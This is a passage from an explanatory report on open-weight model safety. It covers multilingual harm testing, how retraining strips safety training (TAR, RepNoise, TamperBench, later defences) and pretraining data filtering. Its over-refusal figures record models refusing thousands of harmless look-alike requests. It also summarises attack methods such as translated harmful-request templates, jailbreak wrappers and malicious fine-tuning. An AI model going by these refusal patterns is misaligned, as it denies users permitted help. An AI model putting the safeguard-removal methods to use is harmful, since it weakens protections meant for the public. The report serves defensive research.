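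Small minorities also have little influence in a representative sample. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten of its members, who may know far more than the other 990 people about the abuse directed at them. Organisers can recruit extra members of such groups. Requiring agreement across groups also helps, because a large bloc then can't get a statement approved on its own. However, Polis forms its groups from voting patterns, so the people most at risk may not end up in a separate group.

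That requirement also leaves gaps in the rules. In the American exercise, it eliminated both statements that put the common good above individual liberty and statements that did the reverse. One can defend this by arguing that a model used by millions shouldn't take sides. But a user may still ask a question whose answer depends on which matters more, and the model has to respond somehow. If the rules don't cover the question, the response will depend on the judge model or the labels in the safety data.

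### The same request in sixty languages

The prompts for the Apertus charter stage came from an English dataset, so its effect in other languages depended on the model applying what it had learned in English. Hand tests of the first generation gave some reason to doubt that it would. Hernández-Cano and colleagues asked the model about dangerous health beliefs, such as using bleach to cure a virus, and it mostly declined to confirm them. It was less resistant in lower-resource languages, which have little text available for training.

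Automatic graders are inconsistent across languages too. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag a Portuguese exchange in which two people joked about a fight. When Apertus translated the exchange into English, the tool's violence score rose by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, studied the problem on a much larger scale. All three are at ETH Zurich and worked on Apertus 1.5, so they were partly testing their own model. Models with safety training often refuse to translate harmful requests, so the researchers used templates. Google's Gemma 4 finds the few words that make a request harmful and replaces them with labelled gaps. In a request for a way to smuggle a particular drug, for example, the drug's name becomes "illicit substance". Gemma translates the template and then fills the gaps in the new language, and an OpenAI model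 checks the results.

The team fills the gaps in three ways:

- **General harmful details.** These carry the original request into the new language.
- **Local harmful details.** Gemma wrote a "cultural card" for every language other than English, listing relevant groups, events and institutions, and draws on it where something fits.
- **Harmless details.** These produce a request with almost the same wording and an innocent purpose.

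For the resulting collection, MSafeTemp, the team expanded 2,500 English prompts from WildGuardMix into about 1.8 million in 44 languages, keeping 500 of the original prompts and all their variants for testing and using the rest for training. A second test set expands 200 HarmBench requests into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. However, the 1.8 million prompts are variations on only 2,500 ideas, and each variant takes its harm label from the English original. MSafeTemp therefore measures how well a largely English idea of harm carries over into other languages, but it can't show what speakers of those languages would themselves have counted as harmful.

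Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers checked a sample, making 600 judgements in 11 languages. They rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91 per cent of the harmful labels but only 65 per cent of the harmless ones, often because a softened or fictional version still sounded harmful to them. Each language had only one or two raters, so the figures are rough, but the test still seems to overstate how often models refuse truly harmless requests.

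The table gives the main results on the HarmBench part. The first three numeric columns are attack success rates and the last is the over-refusal rate. Lower is better in every column. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard judged the answers.

| Model | English originals | Translated | With local details | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
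| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |

In the most striking result, Olmo 3.1 32B gave no harmful answers to the 200 English requests, but its attack success rate after translation was 13.7 per cent. Tested only in English, it would have seemed as safe as gpt-oss-20b. The translated prompts also contain new details, so language isn't the only difference, but Olmo's rate also rose on the held-out WildGuardMix prompts, from 2.8 to 10.7 per cent.

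Llama, by contrast, gave more harmful answers in English than in translation. Other languages are therefore not always less safe, and developers have to test each model in the languages its users speak. On the HarmBench part, Qwen3.5 27B did well in all the languages tested without refusing much, but on the WildGuardMix part it refused 17 per cent of the harmless requests.

Local details didn't make attacks more effective for most models, but they did expose different failures. When Neuwinger and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed only the details, general and local versions succeeded about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that worked in at least one version worked in both. Even within a single language, testing only one set of details per template would have missed roughly half of the templates that could produce a harmful answer.

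### Fewer harmful answers, more refusals

Between the two generations of Apertus 8B, the attack success rate on translated HarmBench prompts fell from 10.1 to 1.9 per cent, while over-refusal rose from 10.2 to 25.1 per cent. Xu and colleagues saw the same tendency on OR-Bench, a set of English questions that resemble harmful ones. The newer 8B model refused 3.6 per cent of them after supervised fine-tuning and 81.5 per cent by the end of training, and most of the rise came during preference training. Neuwinger and colleagues judge that about 20 per cent of OR-Bench's questions are actually harmful, so some of those refusals were right, but many were not.

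To put numbers on this trade, suppose a service receives a million requests. Assume, purely for illustration, that 1,000 are harmful, 20,000 are harmless but resemble harmful ones, and neither model refuses any of the rest. Applying the two models' rates gives:

| | Apertus 1.0 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, of 1,000 harmful requests | 101 | 19 | −82 |
| Wrongful refusals, of 20,000 look-alikes | 2,040 | 5,020 | +2,980 |

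There are about 36 wrongful refusals for each harmful answer prevented. This ratio depends heavily on the assumed traffic, because for these two models it is 14.9/8.2, or about 1.8, times the number of harmless look-alikes per harmful request. With only two look-alikes per harmful request, there would be fewer than four wrongful refusals for each harmful answer prevented.

Whether preventing the 82 answers justifies the 36 refusals depends on what those answers would have contained. The refusals are easier to justify if the answers would have helped someone poison a relative than if they would have been rude poems. A refusal can also do harm, for example when the user wanted to know whether two medicines are dangerous together. The number of harmless requests refused is probably below 36, because the human raters doubted about a third of the harmless labels.

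The 82 also calls for caution because gpt-oss-safeguard, the model that judged the answers, wrote the safety answers for Apertus 1.5's supervised fine-tuning, so the newer model may have learned this judge's standard. Judges from another model family confirmed the direction of the study's main results on 5,000 answers, but the exact sizes remain uncertain. The improvement also applies mostly to plainly worded requests. When the team wrapped harmful requests in known jailbreaks, the newer 8B model still gave harmful answers 24.6 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent for the older one.

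Reducing harmful answers doesn't always increase wrongful refusals, though. Neuwinger and colleagues trained Apertus 1.5 8B further on refusals and on good answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, then on preference pairs sampled from the model itself. Attack success on the HarmBench part fell from 2.3 to 1.3 per cent and over-refusal from 23.2 to 6.0 per cent, though the starting figures differ slightly from those above. With the traffic assumed above, that means 10 fewer harmful answers and 3,440 fewer wrongful refusals. Refusals on OR-Bench, which the team didn't build, also fell, from 83.2 to 38.4 per cent. Across the study, attack success fell by nearly as much in languages missing from the training data as in those it covered.

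The training also reduced the model's general ability. Its score fell from 80.2 to 72.4 on a school mathematics test and from 70.2 to 64.0 on a broad knowledge test. The same data worked less well on Olmo 3 7B, where attack success fell from 21.5 to 2.9 per cent but over-refusal rose from 2.7 to 19.8 per cent. A public project could give every developer this dataset, but each would still have to tune and test the result on its own model.

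### One request in two places

Even a model that applied its rules perfectly would get requests that are harmful or harmless depending on who is asking and where. For example, a woman might ask in Spanish how doctors use pills to end a pregnancy at eight weeks. In Spain this is ordinary medical information about a legal procedure, but in El Salvador abortion is a crime in all circumstances. MSafeTemp has one cultural card per language, so it can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can a model that sees only the question.

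The charter can support several replies. Clause 4.3 requires the model to refuse requests that involve illegal activity, and read literally, this could mean refusing her whenever the applicable law is unknown. But clause 6.5 cautions against treating one region's rules as universal, and clause 4.2 puts human safety above abstract considerations. A refusal would deny a woman in Madrid information that her doctor would give her, and a woman in San Salvador might go ahead knowing less about the danger signs. The model could ask where she lives, but an honest answer might put her at risk if someone else reads the conversation. Article 6 favors a reply that gives general medical background, notes that the law differs between countries and advises her to see a professional. That seems the best reading, but a judge model that gave more weight to clause 4.3 would train Apertus to refuse.

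Professions raise the same difficulty. A security analyst and a thief may both ask what malicious code does and how it gets past a defence, and closed models blocked Hugging Face's own investigators over requests of this kind. The company that deploys a model often has information that the model lacks. A hospital or a security firm, for example, knows who its staff are and can describe them in the system message, the standing instructions that a deployer places before every conversation. The recommended message for the first Apertus chatbot summarised the charter and included a reminder that regulations vary by jurisdiction. The default message for version 1.5 only identifies the model, and a deployer can replace it.

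A system message doesn't prove who the user is, because anyone who runs the model at home can write that the user is a toxicologist. It makes sense for a model to accept such a claim when a wrong guess would do little damage, and to ignore it when a single answer could help kill many people. A public effort would have to decide where to draw the line between these cases and publish its decision, because developers who reuse its data will inherit it.

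## Making safety training hard to remove

A public effort could write good rules and train a model on them in sixty languages, and someone could still undo the result by retraining the weights. The value of its work therefore depends partly on tamper resistance, which is how hard it is for someone who has the weights to remove a safeguard.

No known method makes a safeguard permanent. Casper and colleagues argue that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal difficult. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare evaluating safeguards to rating safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model's safeguards should likewise specify the attacker's tools and time.

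Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in training steps, which are easy to count. Each step adjusts the model's weights using a small batch of examples. Because batches differ in size, step counts are hard to compare. A thousand steps with 64 examples each use 64,000 examples, counting repeats, while 3,375 steps with eight examples each use only 27,000. Researchers can also measure the number of distinct examples, computing time, money or skill that tampering requires. Tamper resistance looks least impressive when measured in money. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they are unsure how hard it would be to obtain suitable training data.

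Someone who removes a model's refusals gains very little if doing so also destroys its general ability. A defence can therefore work either by preserving the refusals or by making their removal ruin the model.

### Why a little retraining undoes so much

The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse even some techniques meant to resist harmful modification, and ordinary safety training is no harder to reverse.

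The usual explanation for why safety training is easy to remove is that it changes a model's likely outputs but leaves its knowledge intact, as Olmo 3's WMDP scores illustrated. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that knowledge from pretraining is hard to remove afterwards. An attacker can therefore reverse safety training by making refusals unlikely again, without having to teach the model any chemistry.

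Some developers try "unlearning", which is further training intended to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Qi and colleagues found that the knowledge is often easy to recover afterwards. Another approach is to filter the material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

### Losing safeguards by accident

Ordinary customisation can also weaken a safeguard. For example, a travel agency might retrain an open model on thousands of its emails to customers, in which staff never refuse a request. Although the emails are harmless, training on them may make the model more likely to comply with any request, including harmful ones.

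Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, measured how large this effect can be. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.35 after retraining on harmless data and 0.85 after malicious retraining. The 0.35 figure probably overstates the danger to a typical company, because the team tried 40 combinations of training settings for each kind of retraining and reported the most harmful result. However, they only counted results in which the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general knowledge test, so a company that checked only its customised model's general ability might notice nothing wrong.

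Narrow retraining can also change a model's behavior outside the retrained task. In research cited by Bengio and colleagues, models retrained to write insecure computer code gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. Those experiments used deliberately bad code, so they don't establish that a software firm's ordinary archive would have the same effect, but a firm whose archive contains many old security holes has some reason to check for it.

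Qi and colleagues treat accidents as an average-case problem, in which a developer wants to know what usually happens when well-meaning people retrain the model. They treat deliberate attacks as a worst-case problem, in which the developer needs to know the most any attacker could achieve.

### Training against simulated tampering

One of the most closely examined defences is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It rehearses the attack before release. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning, and then repeats the following loop:

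1. Retrain a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the safeguard survived in the copy.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would have achieved less, while also training it on ordinary text to preserve its abilities.

The team ran this loop 750 times to protect against the recovery of weapons knowledge and 100 times to protect refusals. The adjustment is difficult because it would take a great deal of computation to calculate exactly how a small change in the original weights would have affected all 64 steps of the attack. TAR instead uses an approximation that treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It computes the adjustment that would improve the attacked copy and applies it to the original.

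The training looks for weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

The second term has two parts of its own:

L_retain(θ) = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_0(x)‖² ]

- θ stands for the model's weights, and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack.
- E means an average, taken over simulated attacks in the first formula and over ordinary texts x in the second.
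- L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss. It is low when the attacked copy still behaves safely on dangerous material.
- L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token.
- h_θ(x) is the set of numbers that the model computes internally as it processes x, and h_0(x) is the same set for the model before this stage. The squared distance between them penalises changes in how the model handles ordinary text.
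- λ_TR and λ_retain are positive numbers that set the balance between resistance and general ability.

The training aims to keep the model safe after an attack and otherwise unchanged. For biology, the team gave the tamper-resistance loss a weight of 4 (λ_TR) and the retain loss a weight of 1 (λ_retain). Lowering the average tamper-resistance loss by 0.1 could then outweigh a rise of almost 0.4 in the retain loss, so some loss of general ability is unsurprising.

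The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. An earlier method tried to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this produced a huge error in the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the error then fell quickly. For weapons knowledge, TAR instead rewards high entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens. With only four possible tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 would give an entropy of about 0.17 nats, while 0.25 for each would give 1.39 nats. TAR pushes the attacked copy towards even probabilities when it predicts how a text about pathogens continues, and with this loss the defence eventually held for all 64 steps. For refusals, L_TR is the DPO loss, which is low when the attacked copy still prefers the better of two answers.

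### What TAR achieved in its developers' tests

The team applied TAR to Llama 3 8B Instruct and attacked the resulting model in up to 26 ways, for 500 steps by default. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. The first four rows show WMDP scores, where lower means less dangerous knowledge and guessing would score 25. The last two rows show general knowledge scores, where higher is better. RMU is an earlier unlearning method.

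| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| RMU, average after attacks | 64.9 | 46.0 | 42.2 |
| TAR, before attacks | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| TAR, average after attacks | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| General knowledge, no defence | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| General knowledge, TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

On average TAR did far better than RMU, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10.6 points. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the model's score at 30 per cent or below, but six raised it above 50, and the most successful raised it to 68. An attacker who tried several methods and kept the best model would have recovered nearly all of the original 70.5 per cent.

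TAR did much less to protect refusals. After tampering, the defended model still answered 63.9 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model. The defence also lowered the model's score on a test of conversation quality from 8.1 to 6.3, even before any tampering.

The claims for TAR also became more modest. In the 2024 version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues claimed resistance to thousands of steps, with some attacks running to 5,000. In the version published in 2025, they claimed resistance to only hundreds. Between the two versions, they had discussed the work with several of the researchers who were re-testing it, which may explain the change.

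### What outsiders found

Qi and colleagues examined TAR and another defence called RepNoise. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal response to harmful material resembles random noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Qi's team used the developers' own published models and code. For RepNoise, they kept the original attack settings and changed only the order of the training examples in each of five runs. At two of the three main settings, the worst of the five runs left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one. Repeating attacks on TAR with different random choices also broke that defence in some runs. The developers' original results were genuine, but they reflected only one of many possible sets of random choices.

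Even an attack that usually fails is a serious problem for a defence, because the attacker can try again. If an attack succeeds 20 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who makes ten attempts has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Other small changes also mattered, including using a different program to run the same training, slightly different settings and a different format for the test questions. Qi and colleagues mainly object to broad claims based on narrow tests. They accept that these defences may make attacks harder in some cases, and they credit the developers with an early attempt at a difficult problem.

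Casper and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a wider set of studies. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when outsiders run the attacks, the best methods last only several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

### Comparing models and defences in TamperBench

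Defences were hard to compare while every team chose its own attacks and measures. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, a free software toolkit first released in February 2026, to run the same tests on any open-weight model. Their main comparison covers 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with different defences, tested using weights released by the defences' developers.

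The team tested each model against nine kinds of tampering, both harmless and malicious, and searched for the most damaging settings for each. The harmfulness score is the 0-to-1 score described above. The team measured usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and counted a result only if tampering lowered that score by no more than a tenth. Without this rule, the highest harmfulness scores might come from models too damaged to help anyone. For example, when the team ignored usefulness, one attack lowered Qwen3 8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 per cent.

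All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Among the defences applied to Llama, TAR had the clearest effect on the highest score, lowering it by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. A defence called CRL, which trains the model to keep its internal responses to harmful and harmless material apart, barely lowered the MMLU-Pro score. It reduced average harmfulness after harmless retraining from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after malicious retraining stayed at 0.85.

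CRL looks like the better choice for a company worried about accidents. TAR looks slightly better against attackers, but people may not want to use the model it produces.

The team also applied seven defences themselves to three models. Most of the defences barely changed average harmfulness after malicious retraining. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. Two other defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.1 and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more.

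The results improved when the team weakened the attack to at most 64 steps, with only 2 per cent harmful examples in the data, and then tuned two defences to resist it. One of them, Booster, reduces how much the model learns from a simulated harmful step. It cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama 3 8B base model. This weaker attack resembles careless training by a company more than a deliberate attempt to remove safety training, so the result is encouraging for accident prevention. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness still ended at 0.82 or higher with the tuned defences.

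TamperBench mostly covers small models trained to refuse harmful requests, and doesn't test models that lack dangerous knowledge. In a few trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as smaller models from the same families, so size alone doesn't seem to prevent tampering.

### Newer defences and longer attacks

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifteen defences against the removal of safety training, twelve of them published since 2025, and groups them by what they try to deny the attacker. Some, including TAR, try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let the model learn harmful behaviour but try to make it lose its general ability in the process.

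Two defences, SDD and SEAM, are meant to make a model less useful for ordinary tasks if an attacker removes its safety training. SDD trains the model to respond to harmful requests with fluent but unrelated answers. An attacker who wants relevant answers must undo this training, and the developers hope that doing so will also damage the model's ability to follow ordinary instructions. SEAM shapes the model's weights so that a change that improves harmful answers makes ordinary answers worse.

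Zloczower and colleagues argue that all fifteen defences share a weakness. Each is designed against a limited kind of attack, such as a small change in the weights or a short simulated attack, and nothing enforces the protection after release. A developer could simulate longer attacks, but has to stop at some point and publish the model. The attacker can then study the defence and decide how long to train.

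The team applied six of the defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ran the same attack at three training speeds, for 72 runs in total. Each run lasted 3,375 steps, or three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. In every run the model ended more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.37 on the 0-to-1 scale. At the fastest speed, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B scored between 0.515 and 0.527 for harmfulness after the attack, and the undefended version scored 0.528.

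The claim about all 72 runs is weaker than it sounds, because the smallest increase was only 0.022. The table shows how much results varied at the highest speed. General ability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 7B | rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr 7B | rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
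| VAA, Qwen3 8B | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr 7B | never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

Vaccine failed outright, since the attacked model became both more harmful and more capable. On Qwen3, VAA partly succeeded, but in an unintended way, because the attack destroyed much of the model's ability. VAA's result on Zephyr is the best in the study, and harmfulness stayed low at the slower speeds too. But before the attack began, VAA had already removed over a third of Zephyr's general ability, which scored 0.664 without the defence. Each run used one random seed and one set of examples, and the experience with RepNoise makes it unwise to rely on a single success. The study also tested only six of the fifteen defences, and TAR wasn't among them.

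*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to retraining is an incomplete standard, because people who run a model themselves can also manipulate its prompts or internal workings with far fewer resources and without changing the weights.

### Whether partial resistance is worth having

Supporters of these defences can accept nearly all of this evidence and still think the defences are useful. Many people who might misuse a model have only a passing interest in doing so, and some would give up if removing the safeguards took a day of unfamiliar work. Bengio and colleagues describe safety more generally as several imperfect layers, where one may catch what another misses. Tamirisa and colleagues also point out that developers have a duty under existing American-style tort law to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. An imperfect defence can still be a reasonable precaution.

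Layered defences are weaker for open models than for hosted ones. Someone who runs the weights on their own hardware can leave out filters and monitoring, so a defence inside the weights may have to be the only protection.

Critics reply more directly that only one person needs to remove the safeguard. That person can publish the modified weights, and everyone else can download them without any skill. If removal costs $50 and 1,000 people use the result, the cost is five cents each. Thousands of modified models are already available, so this is a realistic account of what happens to popular models. It also undermines the argument about casual misuse, because someone who would never retrain a model may be willing to search for one that someone else has retrained.

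Making safety training hard to remove still has some use against casual misuse, even when people share modified copies. Others have to find a modified copy and trust a file from a stranger, and someone has to repeat the work for each new model. These obstacles matter more for obscure models than for famous ones. But they mostly make a copy harder to find, and they would exist even if the safeguard had been easy to remove.

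The critics' argument assumes that somebody will pay the initial cost, which somebody always will when it is only tens of dollars. If removal cost $500,000, 1,000 users splitting the bill would still pay $500 each, and few people would put up the whole sum to give the result away. A government or a rich criminal group could still afford it and would have no need to share. Raising the cost beyond that of training a comparable model from scratch would add little protection, because an attacker could train one instead. Nothing in the outside tests suggests that current defences make removal cost anywhere near these amounts.

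Partial resistance is easier to justify as protection against accidents, provided that it does little harm to the model's general ability. The travel agency isn't looking for a stripped copy, so it doesn't matter that one exists. The agency benefits if the model it downloaded keeps its safeguards through ordinary customisation. But honest users bear any loss of ability, and if the loss is large they will choose another model, which may have no special protection. Even after tuning, Booster lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 8 percentage points. Companies could already avoid some accidents by mixing refusals into their own training data or repeating the safety tests after customisation.

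A weak defence can do harm if people overestimate it. Qi and colleagues worry that flawed tests create a false sense of security and influence decisions about policy and release. A developer who believed a safeguard would survive 5,000 steps of fine-tuning might publish a model it would otherwise have withheld. If outsiders then found that the safeguard lasted only a few hundred steps, the developer could not recall the weights.

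## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers who add defences after pretraining start with a model that has already learned dangerous material. Those who control pretraining can also use data filtering, which means removing documents on dangerous subjects from the corpus before training begins.

### Refusing and not knowing

Suppose a user asks two models how to make a virus spread more easily, and neither gives a useful answer. The first model learned the relevant research in pretraining but declines to answer. The second never saw that research, so its answer is vague or wrong. Someone who holds the weights would have to do much more work to get a useful answer from the second model.

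If a model was trained on virology and then trained to refuse questions about it, an attacker only has to undo the refusals, because the virology is still in the weights. If the virology was filtered out of the training data, the attacker has to find the missing facts, check them and train the model on enough of them. Filtering also protects against jailbreaks, which can extract the virology from the first model, because the filtered model contains little of it.

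### How Deep Ignorance filtered a corpus

Researchers mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) by training several models from scratch. Their motive, according to EleutherAI's blog post of the same name, was that suppressing knowledge after training is a plausible safeguard only when people use the model through an interface that the developer monitors.

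The team's target was "proxy" knowledge, meaning published biology that is fairly harmless in itself but related to what someone would need to build a biological weapon. The filter worked in three steps:

1. **Make a list of terms.** Meta's Llama 3.3 70B went through 15,231 papers that experts had linked to the target subject, and picked out technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. After a second check for relevance, 6,178 terms remained.
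2. **Search every document.** A simple program looked for these terms. A document with fewer than two of them stayed in the corpus, and more than nine in ten documents passed this way.
3. **Classify the rest.** ModernBERT, a small model that the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, scored the remaining documents in pieces. If any piece scored above roughly 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the whole document went.

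The search took little computation and cleared most documents, so the classifier only had to check the rest. Building and running the whole filter took 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model.

The team compared two main filters. The strong filter removed every document that the search flagged, without using the classifier. This came to 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million out of 410 million, and 9.36 per cent of the documents in a shorter second stage that used higher-quality text. The weak filter was identical in the first stage but used the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96 per cent of the documents.

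Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. In the filtered models' training data, repeats of some of the remaining text or replacement documents made up for the removed text.

### What the filtered models still knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured the target knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP. They changed the test because always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the questions right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. In a second version, the model never saw the four options together, and the team checked which option it gave the highest probability. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

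| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but kept half or more of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the options were shown, perhaps because test-taking tricks still work on some questions. The general scores barely changed. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it isn't good evidence that filtering improves a model.

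The team also tried circuit breaking, a defence added after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal response to dangerous text. On an unfiltered model it did about as well as filtering, slightly better when the answer options were shown and slightly worse when they were hidden. A clear difference between the two approaches appeared only when the team began to tamper with the models.

### How much retraining the models withstood

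The main attack trained each model on papers about the target subject, going through them twice. It ran for 10,000 steps, covered 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two chips. The filtered models resisted it better than the models with circuit breaking, and O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering outperformed defences added after pretraining by more than tenfold.

That figure depends on whether attacks are measured in steps or examples. Among the earlier studies that O'Brien's team lists, the longest attack ran for 3,000 steps, and Qi and colleagues ran theirs for at most 1,000. But Qi's team used batches of up to 64 examples, while O'Brien's used 16. The new attack used 160,000 examples, about two and a half times as many as the 64,000 that Qi's team could have used at most. O'Brien's team also left out TAR, which they considered expensive and delicate, so they didn't compare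 filtering with it directly.

The result is clearer for customisation without harmful intent. When the team retrained the models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores stayed the same. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is unlikely to restore dangerous knowledge by accident, because the documents would have to contain it.

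Filtered models were surprisingly vulnerable to one kind of tampering, in which the team altered the numbers inside the models as they processed a question. The models then gave many more correct answers when the answer options were shown, but not when they were hidden. Adding circuit breaking to filtering reduced this weakness and also helped against prompts that begin with a series of worked examples.

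### Anthropic's experiment and gpt-oss

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. The researchers used a classifier to find and remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained new models on the remaining data. The models' advantage over guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33 per cent, while they kept their useful abilities. For example, if guessing scored 25 points and an unfiltered model scored 40, the filtered model would score about 35.

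By the same measure, the two filters in *Deep Ignorance* cut the advantage by 42 and 50 per cent when the answer options were shown, and by over 80 per cent when they were hidden. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, but both experiments removed a substantial part of the target knowledge without obvious damage elsewhere.

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing an earlier filter, according to company documentation quoted by Fortune (2025). But Casper and colleagues report that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found this filtering ineffective.

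OpenAI may have removed less text. O'Brien's team deliberately cut too much, discarding nearly any document with two technical terms from the list. A filter aimed at openly hazardous passages would leave most of the underlying science in place. Casper and colleagues read the evidence similarly, saying that filtering seems to give lasting protection when it removes a whole scientific field but not when it removes only a niche topic.

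Filtering may also be less effective at larger scale. In a test, the search in *Deep Ignorance* caught about 98 per cent of the relevant documents. If a developer applied an equally good filter to a similar corpus 20 times as large, 20 times as many dangerous documents would slip through, and a larger model might also learn more from each. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

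The tests also differed. Wallace's team trained gpt-oss on biology tasks with web browsing, and a model that can look things up depends less on what it learned in pretraining. Browsing could therefore hide a real effect of the filter.

Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because developers rarely publish how much they removed or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and copyright risks. A public project could help by publishing the share of documents removed at each stage and test scores for filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model.

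Developers who describe their filtering don't always target weapons knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data but leaves detecting individual harms to future work.

### What filtering can't prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous text that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstracts.

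The researchers reply that a person who can search for a document could also read it without the model. This is fair for a single abstract but less convincing for a beginner with 50 papers he can't understand, because the model could explain them and work out how they fit together. The same ability is useful to a company that hosts its model, which could run a filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for researchers it has vetted.

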